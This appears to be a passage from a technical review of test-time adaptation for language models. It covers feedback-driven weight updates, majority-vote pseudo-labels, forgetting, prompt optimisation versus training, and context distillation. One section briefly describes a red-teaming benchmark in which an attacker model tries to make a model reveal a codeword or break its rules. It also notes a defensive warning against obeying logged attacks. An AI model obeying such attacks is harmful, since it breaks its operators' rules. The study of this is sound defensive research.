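The other answers have r = 0, so they keep their proportions and together rise from 0.40 to 0.64. Suppose 0.05 of the original 0.40 belonged to the same answer in a better tone and 0.35 to wrong answers. The last column shows what happens if the model repeats its answer and the user rejects it again.

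| Answer | Before | After one rejection | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, disliked tone | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Correct, better tone | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Wrong | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

The chance of a correct answer falls from 65% to 27%, although the user never objected to the facts. A real update could lower it further than the table shows, because the brusque and polite versions share most of their words, so making the brusque one less likely may also make the polite one less likely.

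ROSA's convergence proof does not rule this out. It guarantees only that the answer the user wants, the correct one in a better tone, becomes more probable, and that does happen here. The proof does not distinguish a wrong tone from a wrong fact. Even its limited guarantee fails if the user rejects an acceptable answer. In the proof, the distance between the model and the user's ideal (a KL divergence) changes by ln Z + P/β, where Z is the 0.621 above and P is the probability that the ideal model gives to the rejected answer. If that answer was the only acceptable one, P is 1 and the distance grows by 0.52.

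The main experiments on ROSA don't test this case, because a program rejected only answers that didn't match the known solution. Wei and colleagues did vary the wording of the complaint, from "Incorrect" to a polite request to review the steps, but every complaint was still true. Accuracy changed by about 4 points at most. *Words & Weights* attributes ROSA's early plateau to overfitting on noisy or ambiguous conversations, but its main tests also took their rewards from known answers, so this explanation remains a guess. The plateau also may not be inevitable, since in a longer test by Wei and colleagues with Qwen3-0.6B on competition mathematics, ROSA's accuracy rose from 50.2% after ten turns to 64.8% after twenty.

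ROSA's closest test to the example used ALOE, in which the model has to discover the preferences of 100 invented people over ten turns. GPT-5.6 scored each reply from 1 to 5 for how well it suited the person, and ROSA trained the model on those scores. The average rose from 3.78 without updates to 4.40 with them. ROSA can evidently learn from feedback about style, but GPT-5.6 supplied both the training reward and the reported score, and the score did not measure whether the replies stayed factually correct.

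The KL penalty limits the damage from one mistaken rejection. In the example, the probability of the correct answer falls to 0.03 with β = 0.25 but only to 0.46 with β = 1.75. When Wei and colleagues varied β over this range with reliable feedback, smaller values improved accuracy faster at first, but all of them reached a similar level after ten turns. A large β therefore seems to have little downside, though its benefit under noisy feedback is derived from the formula, not from an experiment. Resetting the weights when the conversation ends keeps a mistaken update from affecting anyone else, but it doesn't help the current user. Rewriting a vague complaint as a clear instruction before training on it is another safeguard.

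### When the most common answer is wrong

TTRL needs no user, because it uses the model's most common answer as the label. Suppose the model gives the correct answer to a question 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. In a typical group of 20 attempts, 8 are correct, 9 give the common wrong answer and 3 give other wrong answers. The common wrong answer becomes the label, so the mean reward is 0.45. Each of the 9 attempts that gave it gets an advantage of +0.55, and each of the 8 correct attempts gets −0.45. With an answer key, each correct attempt would have gotten +0.60 and each wrong one −0.40.

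Training on a wrong label makes the next label more likely to be wrong, so a few early votes can decide which answer the model settles on. With 64 attempts, the wrong answer initially gets more votes than the correct one about 64% of the time. If one update then multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 1.5, its probability rises to 55%, the correct answer's falls to 33%, and the wrong answer wins the next vote 97% of the time. If the correct answer had won the first vote and its odds had grown by the same factor, it would have won the next vote 84% of the time.

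Sampling more attempts doesn't solve this problem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* separates errors due to chance in a small sample from errors that occur because the model's most common answer is wrong. Going from 16 to 64 attempts reduced the first kind and made training steadier. But in the example above, going from 64 to 1,024 attempts would raise the wrong answer's chance of winning the vote from 64% to 96%.

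The paper also reports a complete collapse when Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on AIME 2025, a competition far too hard for it. Its majority answers were almost always wrong, and agreement among its attempts rose to nearly 100% while accuracy fell to zero. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the majority is wrong far more often on harder benchmarks, so TTRL is least reliable on the problems where a model most needs help.

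Average accuracy can hide this damage. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems through training in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They call a problem "learned" if the model could solve it only after training, and "degraded" if the model could solve it at first but became less accurate on it. The table gives their results on MATH-500, in percent.

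| Model | Accuracy before and after TTRL | Problems learned | Problems degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.9 → 52.1 | 0.2 | 53.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.2 → 81.0 | 0.6 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.9 → 89.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from problems where the majority answer was already right and training made single answers agree with it. If Llama had lost all ability to solve the 53.8% of problems that degraded, its accuracy could not have exceeded 46.2%, but it reached 52.1%. Either the model still solved many of those problems some of the time, or the accuracy was measured at an earlier point in training.

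The trajectories support the view that early votes decide the outcome. On problems that Llama ended up failing or doing worse on, the correct answer at first won the vote about 58% of the time. By the last third of training it almost never did, and problems that had degraded rarely recovered. Lin and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no answer key. The rate at which a problem's majority answer changed from one step to the next rose early, while several answers were competing, and dropped before accuracy visibly fell.

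### Filtering the votes

One remedy is to give no positive reward when the vote is close. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a label only if the leading answer's share of the votes and its lead over the second answer are both large enough. With a required lead of 10 points, the vote of 45% to 40% would produce no label. Close votes are especially harmful in the original version of GRPO, which divides advantages by their standard deviation. If a share f of the attempts agrees with the label, each of those attempts gets an advantage of √((1 − f)/f). That is 0.33 when nine in ten agree, 1 when half agree and 3 when one in ten agrees, so attempts that match the least trustworthy labels get the largest advantages. But a threshold can't catch a wrong answer that nearly all attempts share, which is how the collapse on AIME 2025 ended.

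Lin and colleagues tested a combination of three filters, called TTRL-Guard:

- It shrinks the reward for problems whose majority answer has changed often in recent steps.
- It gives a small reward to a minority answer with at least a quarter of the votes. The correct answer with 40% in the example would qualify.
- It often skips problems whose attempts once disagreed and now strongly agree, because the model may have settled on a wrong answer.

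For Llama-3.2-3B, the filters cut the share of degraded problems from 60.2% to 28.0%. They also raised its average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks from 24.1% with plain TTRL to 29.2%. Average accuracy rose from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. Another method, SCOPE, which weights votes by the model's confidence in its reasoning steps, did slightly better on Llama, with 29.6%.

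How much TTRL-Guard helps depends on the baseline. On MATH-500, it brought Llama-3.2-3B to 57.3%, compared with 52.1% for plain TTRL in the same experiments. But Zuo and colleagues had reported 61.6% for plain TTRL with the same model and benchmark. The filters clearly reduced the damage in Lin and colleagues' runs, but a well-tuned run may have less damage to prevent.

Outside information is a more direct remedy. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives more weight in the vote to answers that a tool has verified, which can overturn a wrong majority. Filters that use only the votes can detect a wrong majority only from the pattern of agreement. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a majority label discards part of that pattern, since a narrow win and a large one produce the same label.

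### Several large steps on a single prompt

Methods that train on the question alone don't reward wrong answers, but they can still ruin the model's output. Xu and colleagues compared a fixed learning rate with the learned step sizes that their small network outputs. The table gives the average loss per token of the correct answer (lower is better) on AdaptEval, a mixture of specialist questions, general instructions and reasoning problems.

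| Steps on the prompt | Llama 3.3 70B, fixed rate | Llama 3.3 70B, learned sizes | Qwen3-32B, fixed rate | Qwen3-32B, learned sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.21 | 2.21 | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 2.19 | 1.66 | 2.18 | 2.11 |
| 2 | 5.85 | 1.67 | 2.18 | 1.92 |
| 5 | 11.50 | 1.70 | 2.17 | 1.89 |

Five steps at the fixed learning rate cut Llama's ROUGE score from 23.3 to 0.3, leaving its answers with almost no words in common with the reference answers. The same rate hardly changed Qwen3-32B, so a learning rate that is safe for one model can ruin another's answers.

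A calculation shows how one learning rate η can suit some weights and not others. Let w be a weight's distance from its best value, and let the loss be ½ · a · w², where a measures how steeply the loss curves. The slope is a · w, so a gradient step changes w to (1 − ηa) · w. With η = 0.5 and a = 1, each step halves the distance. With a = 6, each step multiplies w by −2, so the weight overshoots its best value and ends up twice as far away on the other side. After five steps it is 32 times as far away as it started. The model may also fit the wording of the prompt too closely, at the expense of the answer. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes.

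The learned step sizes prevented the collapse, and after five steps they raised Llama's ROUGE score to 27.3. They were largest at the first step and shrank quickly, and they could differ by orders of magnitude between neighbouring layers. The comparison with a fixed rate somewhat favours the learned step sizes. For at least the smaller models, the fixed rate was 0.05, five times the base rate that the network scaled. A lower fixed rate might have avoided much of the damage, though perhaps with little benefit. The network also trained on about 30,000 examples with known answers for each pair of model and dataset, which an operator may not have.

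The learned step sizes didn't help everywhere either. On NQ-Open, a set of short factual questions without a source text, the ROUGE score of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell from 27.7 to 25.1 after five steps, compared with 2.9 at the fixed rate. On SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given passage, a version with one learned rate for all layers lowered Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score from 77.2 to 54.0. This version generally improved the loss, so a lower loss doesn't guarantee better answers.

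Saka stabilised updates with a cruder method. He applied dynamic evaluation to an 8-billion-weight diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. At the learning rate that worked for ordinary models, its loss on the first book rose from 9.3 to 41.6. With a much lower rate and a cap on the size of each update, the loss fell on all ten books, by 8% on average. He changed the rate and the cap together, so the result doesn't show which was needed.

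### Damage that carries over to other tasks

Updates that remain in place can degrade skills unrelated to the new material. Saka trained Qwen3-4B on 30 facts one after another, with 20 passes of next-token training on each. The table gives the model's scores in percent before and after this training, with GSM8K and the other tests limited to 200 questions each.

| Test | Before | After 30 facts |
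|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, answer in the required format | 86.5 | 48.5 |
| GSM8K, any recognisable answer | 86.0 | 72.0 |
| MMLU, multiple-choice knowledge questions | 71.5 | 72.2 |
| IFEval, following exact instructions | 18.5 | 15.0 |

The update that caused this damage let the model recall 23% of the facts when the question was rephrased. Much of the loss on GSM8K came from formatting, because 94 of the 200 solutions no longer marked their final answer. But accuracy still fell by 14 points when the grader ignored the format. The weights had changed by only 0.48% of their size. Training at a fifth of the learning rate stored less than half as much and still lowered accuracy by 36 points under the strict grading, so a smaller step was not enough to prevent the damage.

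The training objective mattered more than the size of the change. When Saka instead trained Qwen3-8B to reproduce the judgements it had made with a rule in its context, the weights changed more, but accuracy on GSM8K changed by no more than 1.5 points. The comparison is uneven because this experiment used one rule and a larger model, while the other used 30 facts and a smaller model.

A small adapter limits how many numbers can change, but the model can still lose other skills. In one of Saka's runs, a rank-16 adapter learned a new rule almost perfectly, while the model's score for following a different rule in its prompt fell from 0.77 to 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a quarter of the learning rate, and the model's own judgements as labels instead of the correct answers, the adapter learned the new rule less fully, but the other score fell only from 0.82 to 0.81.

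Wei and colleagues tested for forgetting by applying ten ROSA updates in a row to Qwen3-0.6B on mathematics problems it had failed to solve. These updates use a rank-1 adapter on the output layer and the KL penalty. MMLU accuracy went from 51.0% to 51.4%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 18.20. These results are encouraging, but MMLU may be a poor test for forgetting, because in Saka's results MMLU scores did not reflect damage that was obvious on GSM8K. A better test would be to have the model write out solutions to problems unrelated to the update.

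Resetting the weights between tasks prevents lasting damage, because each task begins with the original model, but it also discards anything useful the model learned. On BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of difficult programming tasks, Qwen3-8B solved 3% without updates and 14% when ROSA reset its weights after each task. It solved 16% when ROSA kept the updates, and 19% when it also learned from its successes. Keeping the updates did no visible harm here, perhaps because the tasks were all of one kind. Forgetting is a greater risk when the tasks differ, and prolonged training may also make it harder for a model to learn later tasks.

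Replay, which mixes old examples into the new training, is a common guard against forgetting in ordinary training. Saka's model learned its 30 facts without replay, so his experiment shows a need for protection but not whether replay would provide it. Replay also requires the operator to store suitable examples and use compute on them at every update. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (Hwang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a related guard, adding the ordinary next-token loss to its reinforcement-learning loss to prevent forgetting. Its main results compare this mixture with next-token training alone, which does not isolate how much forgetting the added loss prevents.

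### Groups with equal rewards

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same reward, because every advantage is zero. When every attempt fails, increasing the group size helps only slowly. At a success rate of 2%, a group needs 114 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. In TTRL, the same problem occurs when all the attempts at a question give the same wrong answer. They all match the label and get a reward of 1, so further training on that question can't correct the mistake.

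Dropping these groups from a batch saves the compute of training on them and stops them from diluting the average. If the attempts within each of six groups out of eight have equal rewards, the average gradient over the whole batch is only a quarter of the average over the two useful groups. But filtering adds no information about the six tasks it removes. Getting that information requires a reward that distinguishes between failed attempts. When training models to continue a text, Hwang and colleagues reward the fraction of tokens that match the original, so a continuation with three of five tokens right scores 0.6 instead of 0.

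The best evidence for finer rewards comes from ROSA, which has no group and can learn from a single failure. Wei and colleagues compared different rewards for Qwen3-0.6B on competition mathematics. Accuracy within ten turns was 50.2% when the reward recorded only whether the final answer was right, and 51.8% when a judge graded the whole solution on a five-point scale. It reached 60.4% when GPT-5.2 judged each step of the reasoning and ROSA updated the weights on the steps that were wrong. Locating the error therefore helped much more than grading the whole solution on a finer scale. But GPT-5.2 is far stronger than the model it was correcting, and anyone deploying such a system would have to pay for GPT-5.2 to judge every step.

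## Prompting and training compared: results and costs

Prompting and training can both fail, so choosing between them requires experiments that test both on the same tasks. The results of these experiments conflict. In one, a prompt optimiser beat reinforcement learning on five of six benchmarks. In another, updating the weights led to three times the success rate of learning from context. The results make more sense when grouped by what the model had to learn: a new fact, a changed fact, a convention of its environment, or a skill.

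### New facts

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares giving Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts in its context with ordinary fine-tuning on those facts for 200 to 1,000 steps. Most of the datasets used nonsense words, so the model couldn't have known the facts already. The questions were about what follows from the text rather than what it states directly.

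One dataset describes fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". In the test, the model must choose which of four people a description fits. It was nearly always right when all the dataset's sentences were in its context. After training on them, it was nearly always wrong, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The training sentences had put the tested names before their descriptions, and the model chose other names that it had been trained to produce after a description.

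Fine-tuning did less badly where the facts supported one another. In a made-up world of 110 categories, described in 2,200 short documents, the trained model answered reversed questions better than chance. Putting the documents in the prompt still worked better for reversals and syllogisms, but it hardly helped with categories that had only one fact in the documents.

The advantage of context depends on the model. On some tests, including syllogisms, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse with the documents in context than after training on them. Even the larger model had trouble with very long contexts, so for the largest datasets Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt. When they had a model write rephrasings, reversals and inferences and added these to the training data, the trained model often did better than the one with the documents in context.

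### Facts that change

Adapting a deployed model also requires replacing facts it has already learned. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested eight methods on Qwen3-8B with edits to Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. Each of three stages had 500 changed facts for training, and the test covered 50 changed and 50 unchanged facts. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, with 0.18 after the first stage and 0.24 after the last, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. The score of SDFT, a form of self-distillation, fell from 0.30 to 0.15 on unchanged facts. GRPO averaged 0.016 above the unadapted model, and its best gain was 0.062. The paper concludes that prompt methods learn changes quickly but damage other knowledge, that distillation is slow to replace outdated facts, and that online reinforcement learning handles changed facts best.

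The evidence for this ranking is weak. Each of the 50 questions is worth 0.02, so GRPO's average gain is less than one question. GEPA chose its prompts by their score on validation questions about changed facts, which probably helped it there.

The paper's appendix repeats the test on a cleaned version of the data. Many of the original "changes" were only reformatted names or reordered lists. The cleaned version keeps the real updates and gives partial credit for partly correct answers. On this version, SDFT did no harm to unchanged facts, but it didn't learn the changed ones either. GRPO and a method the paper calls SDPO both reached about 0.22 in the last stage, compared with 0.17 for the unadapted model. Most of the damage from distillation in the original test was therefore an artefact of the data, though SDFT was still slow to learn.

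That slowness probably comes from the way the paper adapted SDFT. In the original method, the model learns to match its own predictions made with a demonstration in context. Here it learns to match the predictions of the model from the previous stage, which still gives the old answers. The paper's SDPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers, so it also differs from the self-distillation that Mirtaheri and colleagues use. Neither result shows how well a model can learn a changed fact from a version of itself that has the fact in context.

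No method learned more than a small part of the changes. The four methods that trained all the weights had only about 16 gradient steps per stage, and Saka's experiment with 30 facts suggests that more training would have damaged other skills. The obvious remedy is to look up the relevant article for each question, which none of the eight methods does. An up-to-date fact in the context is more reliable than any of these updates, as long as the context doesn't also contain the old version.

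### Conventions of an environment

Removing the old version is easy if someone knows what has changed, but often the agent has to notice the change on its own. In one task from *Continual Learning Bench*, an agent answers 40 questions about a product-review database that uses cryptic names. A column called vrf records whether a purchase was verified, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and gets a higher reward for using fewer, so remembering these conventions helps. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and reformats columns. Agents often stuck to wrong early conclusions even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

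The benchmark has six such tasks, including demand forecasting, poker and work on a codebase. Its main measure is the gain from experience as a share of the possible gain. If an agent scores 0.40 when it starts every question afresh and 0.55 when it keeps its experience, and the maximum score is 1, its gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%. The table gives the average gain and the cost of one run for some of the systems.

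| What the agent keeps | Model | Gain (%) | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 30.4 |
| Its own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 | 31.5 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 18.4 |
| Short memories, retrieved by similarity (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 | 18.3 |
| ACE's list of lessons | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 | 62.8 |
| Its own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 | 14.3 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 | 7.6 |

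With GPT-5.4, ACE cost more than three times as much as the full history and gained less than half as much. But the full history wasn't the best for every model. It tied with Mem0 on GPT-5.4, where its confidence interval runs from 11% to 29%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained slightly more from its own notes (9.4%) than from the full history (6.2%). The sequences are also only tens of questions long, which suits a method that keeps everything. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, cites this result alongside other benchmarks on which memory systems made agents worse. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) includes the full history among its strong baselines for newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

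*Continual Learning Bench* didn't test any weight updates, so it can't show that prompting is the better way to learn conventions. But it does show that a weight-update method should have to beat an agent with its full history in the prompt, not just one that remembers nothing. Mirtaheri and colleagues make that harder comparison on streams of agent tasks.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested both prompting and training on chains of actions in a simulated Gmail. ACE, a prompting method, raised Qwen3-32B's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning on a larger model's successful runs raised Qwen3-8B's from zero to 40.0%. Both methods clearly helped, but they can't be ranked because they were tested on different models.

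### Skills

The two direct comparisons on skills had opposite results. Agrawal and colleagues gave GEPA and GRPO the same training tasks for Qwen3 8B and scored both on new tasks. GRPO trained a rank-16 adapter for 500 steps, making 12 attempts at each of 4 tasks per step, or 24,000 attempts per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Unadapted | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions over several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
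| HoVer (checking claims against several articles) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

HotpotQA and HoVer account for more than nine-tenths of GEPA's average lead. In both, the system searches Wikipedia in several rounds. GEPA gets feedback that lists the documents still to be found, while GRPO gets only a score. The two methods therefore differ in the feedback they receive as well as in whether they change the prompt or the weights. On AIME, GRPO leads by 6 points, or about two of the 30 problems.

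The training sets were small, which probably favoured prompts. HotpotQA, HoVer and IFBench had 150 training tasks each, so GRPO went through each task about 13 times. The small adapter doesn't seem to have caused GRPO's weak results, because training all the weights left a similar gap on a version of HoVer.

Longer training favours updating the weights over changing the prompt. Tiwari and colleagues, with Agrawal again among the lead authors, ran reinforcement learning for up to 1,500 steps on predicting a program's output, on mathematics and on a harder version of HoVer. They write that adapting the context alone typically can't match weight updates. GEPA reaches its limit early and with little compute, so the result of such a comparison depends partly on when training stops.

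Lampinen and colleagues found something similar with a made-up procedure that resembles differentiation. It adds the exponent to the coefficient and then raises the exponent by 2, so 3x² becomes 5x⁴. With few examples, the model generally did better with them in context than after training on them. Extra examples steadily improved the trained model but made little difference when given in context.

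The strongest result for weight updates is in *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026). Qwen3-8B starts each scenario with several rules, such as never revealing a codeword and always writing in formal English. A second model has three tries to make it break a rule and receives the result after each try. A program checks every reply. Qwen3-8B goes through 100 scenarios once each while its adapter trains in the background. GRPO can't be used here because it needs a group of attempts at the same scenario, so Fallah and colleagues used methods that learn from single attempts. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B kept to its rules, in percent.

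| Method | Scenarios not yet seen | All scenarios at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | 27.2 |
| Past feedback in context | 28.3 | 24.1 |
| REINFORCE++ (reinforcement learning) | 37.0 | 43.9 |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 37.6 | 49.0 |
| Self-distillation | 61.2 | 75.2 |

The last column includes scenarios the model had trained on, so the middle column is the fairer test. Self-distillation still more than doubled the success rate there. It also did much better than the two reinforcement-learning methods, but it used the checker's written feedback, while they used only pass or fail. GEPA had the same advantage over GRPO on HotpotQA and HoVer, so the kind of feedback may matter as much as whether the change goes into the prompt or the weights.

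Written feedback alone was not enough, since the context baseline had it too. But that baseline was a plain log of past attacks, verdicts and feedback, limited to 20,000 tokens. Unlike ACE, it did not use a model to turn the log into advice, and unlike GEPA, it did not search for better instructions by testing different ones. Fallah and colleagues argue that examples can't help a defender much anyway, because each scenario combines different rules and the attacker needs to break only one. The task calls for a general habit of obeying the rules under pressure, which log entries don't provide.

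### Noisy rewards and a series of tasks

Reinforcement learning does badly when rewards are mostly luck. In another test from *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, the model reads a company's annual report and predicts whether its share price will rise or fall over the next 30 days. If a careful reading of certain reports points to a rise and is right 55% of the time, GRPO penalises that reading on the other 45% of those reports. In the experiment, GRPO's accuracy fell on both past and future years. GEPA also did worse on future years.

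SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%. It stays close to earlier predictions, which made it slow to learn changed facts but seems to have protected it from the noise. However, the final average covers only one year, with 50 reports, so its standard error is about 7 points.

The same paper also trained the model on tool use, then on questions about financial reports, then on biology, with 500 examples of each. GEPA improved by almost 40% on finance but lost nearly all of that when it moved on to biology. SDFT was the only method that ended at or above the starting score on all three tasks. However, each task requires a different answer format, and an answer in the wrong format scores zero. The experiment carries one prompt from task to task, so a prompt rewritten for biology may specify the wrong format for finance. An operator who can tell the tasks apart could keep three prompts,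 so the forgetting is a problem only if one prompt has to handle all the requests.

### Running costs

A longer prompt adds computation to every call, while most of the computation for training happens before the first call. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading or writing it. If each attempt has 1,000 tokens, GRPO's 24,000 attempts take as much computation as reading 96 million tokens, with 24 million for writing them and 72 million for training on them. GEPA's average of 3,936 attempts takes as much as reading about 4 million tokens, not counting the calls that revise the prompt. If the new prompt is 2,000 tokens longer than the old one, the extra reading cancels GEPA's saving after about 46,000 calls, or later if the prompt is cached. A busy service may make that many calls in a day, but an internal tool may never make that many.

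Full histories become expensive much faster. Suppose an agent adds 5,000 tokens per task and reads its whole history once for each new task. It reads 3.9 million tokens of history over 40 tasks and 15.8 million over 80, so doubling the number of tasks roughly quadruples the tokens it reads.

Graded attempts can be the largest expense, especially if people do the grading. GEPA uses most of its attempts to compare prompts, and it needed only 79 to 737 attempts on training tasks to find its best prompts. Weight updates don't always need thousands of attempts either, and the model in *CLaaS* produced at most 300 graded replies, three in each scenario. The system kept each attempt available for up to 50 updates. Discarding attempts after one update lowered the final score of self-distillation from 75.2% to 45.3%. Too much reuse can hurt training, because old attempts become less like what the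 updated model would write. REINFORCE++ improved with reuse over 25 updates but collapsed with 50.

Each update took 5 to 10 seconds and ran while the model was working on other scenarios, so it caused little delay. But the updates needed a second H100 processor, separate from the one that ran the model.

Personal adapters also take up memory. The rank-32 adapter in *CLaaS* has about 87 million parameters, or 175 megabytes at two bytes each, so adapters for a thousand users would take 175 gigabytes. The text of a 2,000-token prompt takes only about 10 kilobytes, but caching its keys and values for Qwen3-8B takes about 295 megabytes, more than the adapter.

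Prompting also works with models whose weights are not available. GEPA optimised prompts for GPT-4.1 Mini through OpenAI's API for $86 in total across the six benchmarks. Lampinen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, could fine-tune Gemini, but outside customers can train a closed model only with the methods, if any, that its provider offers.

### Reading, undoing and containing a change

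A person can read a prompt and often see what went wrong. On the annual reports, GEPA's prompts were full of general advice about financial analysis but didn't tell the model which sections to ignore. An operator can't check an adapter this way, but can test the model's answers or measure how far its predictions have moved from the original model's. Testing reveals only the problems that someone thought to look for. Reading a prompt can also miss problems, as Agrawal and colleagues' harmless-looking remarks about honey and dolphins showed.

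Restoring the old prompt or removing the adapter undoes a change completely, but removing a single lesson is harder from weights than from a prompt. If one user plants a false claim in an agent's notes, the operator can delete that entry and any others based on it. In *CLaaS*, every update starts from the previous weights and uses a random mix of stored attempts. To remove the effect of one bad attempt, the operator has to return to an adapter saved before that attempt and repeat the later training without it, which requires regular backups and a record of the training data.

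A prompt affects only the calls that include it, but an adapter affects every call made while the adapter is active. Hou and colleagues cite the TRACE benchmark, on which training on one task after another weakened general ability, instruction following and safety alignment. They also cite evidence that part of such a loss can be recovered, because the model still has the underlying knowledge. *CLaaS* measured forgetting only on earlier scenarios of the same kind, so its results don't show whether the model got worse at ordinary requests.

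Training can also make a model worse at learning later tasks. Tiwari and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and another on physics, then gave both 400 steps of reinforcement learning on the harder version of HoVer. The physics model reached 19.9%, while the mathematics model fell to about 0% within 40 steps and stayed there.

Text in the context carries a different risk, because the model may follow it as an instruction. The log in *CLaaS* contains messages written to make the model break its rules, so Fallah and colleagues had to add a warning not to obey them. A model that has learned from the same attacks through its weights doesn't need them in its context.

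## Moving what the context taught into the weights

An agent with good notes has to process them again on every call, and they eventually fill its context window. The simplest way to combine adaptation by prompt and by weights is to put the notes in the context first, then train the weights until the model behaves the same way without them. Researchers call this context distillation. The model with the notes in its context is the teacher for a student model that doesn't have them. Both usually start with the same weights, so at first only their inputs differ.

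### Copying a model that has the notes

Suppose a shop's database stores prices in cents, and a user asks for products under $50. Query A compares the price with 5,000 and query B compares it with 50. With a note about the cents in its context, the model writes A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Without the note, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. The loss is the KL divergence between the two predictions, where π_T is the teacher:

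L(θ) = Σ π_θ(y | x) · log( π_θ(y | x) / π_T(y | c, x) ), summed over the answers y

In the example this is

0.3 · ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.1) = −0.33 + 1.36 = 1.03

Suppose the student has a single weight w and writes A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)), so w starts at −0.85. The slope of the loss at that point is −0.64. One gradient step with η = 1 moves w to −0.21, which raises the probability of A to 0.45 and lowers the loss to 0.63. The loss reaches zero when the student also writes A with probability 0.9.

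This calculation doesn't depend on A being correct, so the method needs no answer key. However, it also moves a wrong note into the weights as easily as a right one.

The divergence isn't symmetric, and some methods swap the teacher and the student in the formula. Suppose the teacher gives B a probability of 0.001 and the student gives it 0.2. The formula above yields a loss of 0.88, while the swapped version yields 0.22. The formula above is stricter when the student produces answers the teacher would almost never produce, whereas the swapped version is stricter when the student leaves out answers the teacher might produce. Swapping can therefore push a small model to spread its probability over answers it can't reproduce properly.

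### From the teacher's text to the student's own

In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) had an 11-billion-weight model, the teacher, make up practice inputs and answer them with full instructions and examples in its prompt. They then trained a copy, the student, to give the same answers without the instructions. On ten language tasks, the student's average ROUGE score rose from 9.0 to 34.7, compared with 43.4 for the teacher. The student gained about three-quarters of the benefit of the full prompt while processing 11 times fewer tokens.

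Distillation can also move solved examples into the weights. On Spider, a test of turning questions into database queries, distilling eight examples beat ordinary gradient training on the same examples by 9%. Ordinary training uses only the eight given answers, whereas distillation uses the teacher's answers to many new questions, so the student also learns how the teacher generalises. Lampinen and colleagues similarly found that models often generalise better from text in context than from training on it.

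In this version the student trains on text that the teacher wrote. Once deployed, it has to continue its own text, and an early mistake can lead to a situation that never came up in training. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, therefore let the student write the practice answers itself, without the notes. The teacher has the notes and reads the student's answer token by token, and the loss compares their predictions at each position:

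L(θ) = average of (1/T) · Σ KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_T(· | c, x, y_<t) ) over answers y drawn from π_θ(· | x)

Here T is the answer's length, and y_<t is the part of the answer before token t. "On-policy" means the model being trained writes the text it is trained on.

The table gives accuracy in percent. For mathematics and Frozen Lake, a game in which the player crosses a grid without falling into a hole, the context was a list of lessons that the model drew from its own attempts without seeing correct answers. For the medical and safety questions, the context was a system prompt optimised by another method.

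| Model and task | No context | In context | Distilled from the teacher's text | Distilled on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 75.0 | 77.6 | 78.5 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake | 6.3 | 20.2 | 22.9 | 26.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical questions | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, safety questions | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |

The student without the context did better than the original model with it in every row. Ye and colleagues point out that the student also practised on problems that the lessons didn't draw on. Part of its lead on mathematics and Frozen Lake is probably luck, because they saved its weights every two steps and reported the version with the highest test accuracy, while the original model had only one version. Frozen Lake has only 128 test games, so the standard error of a score near 25% is almost 4 points, and the best of 25 saved versions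 can easily score several points above its true accuracy.

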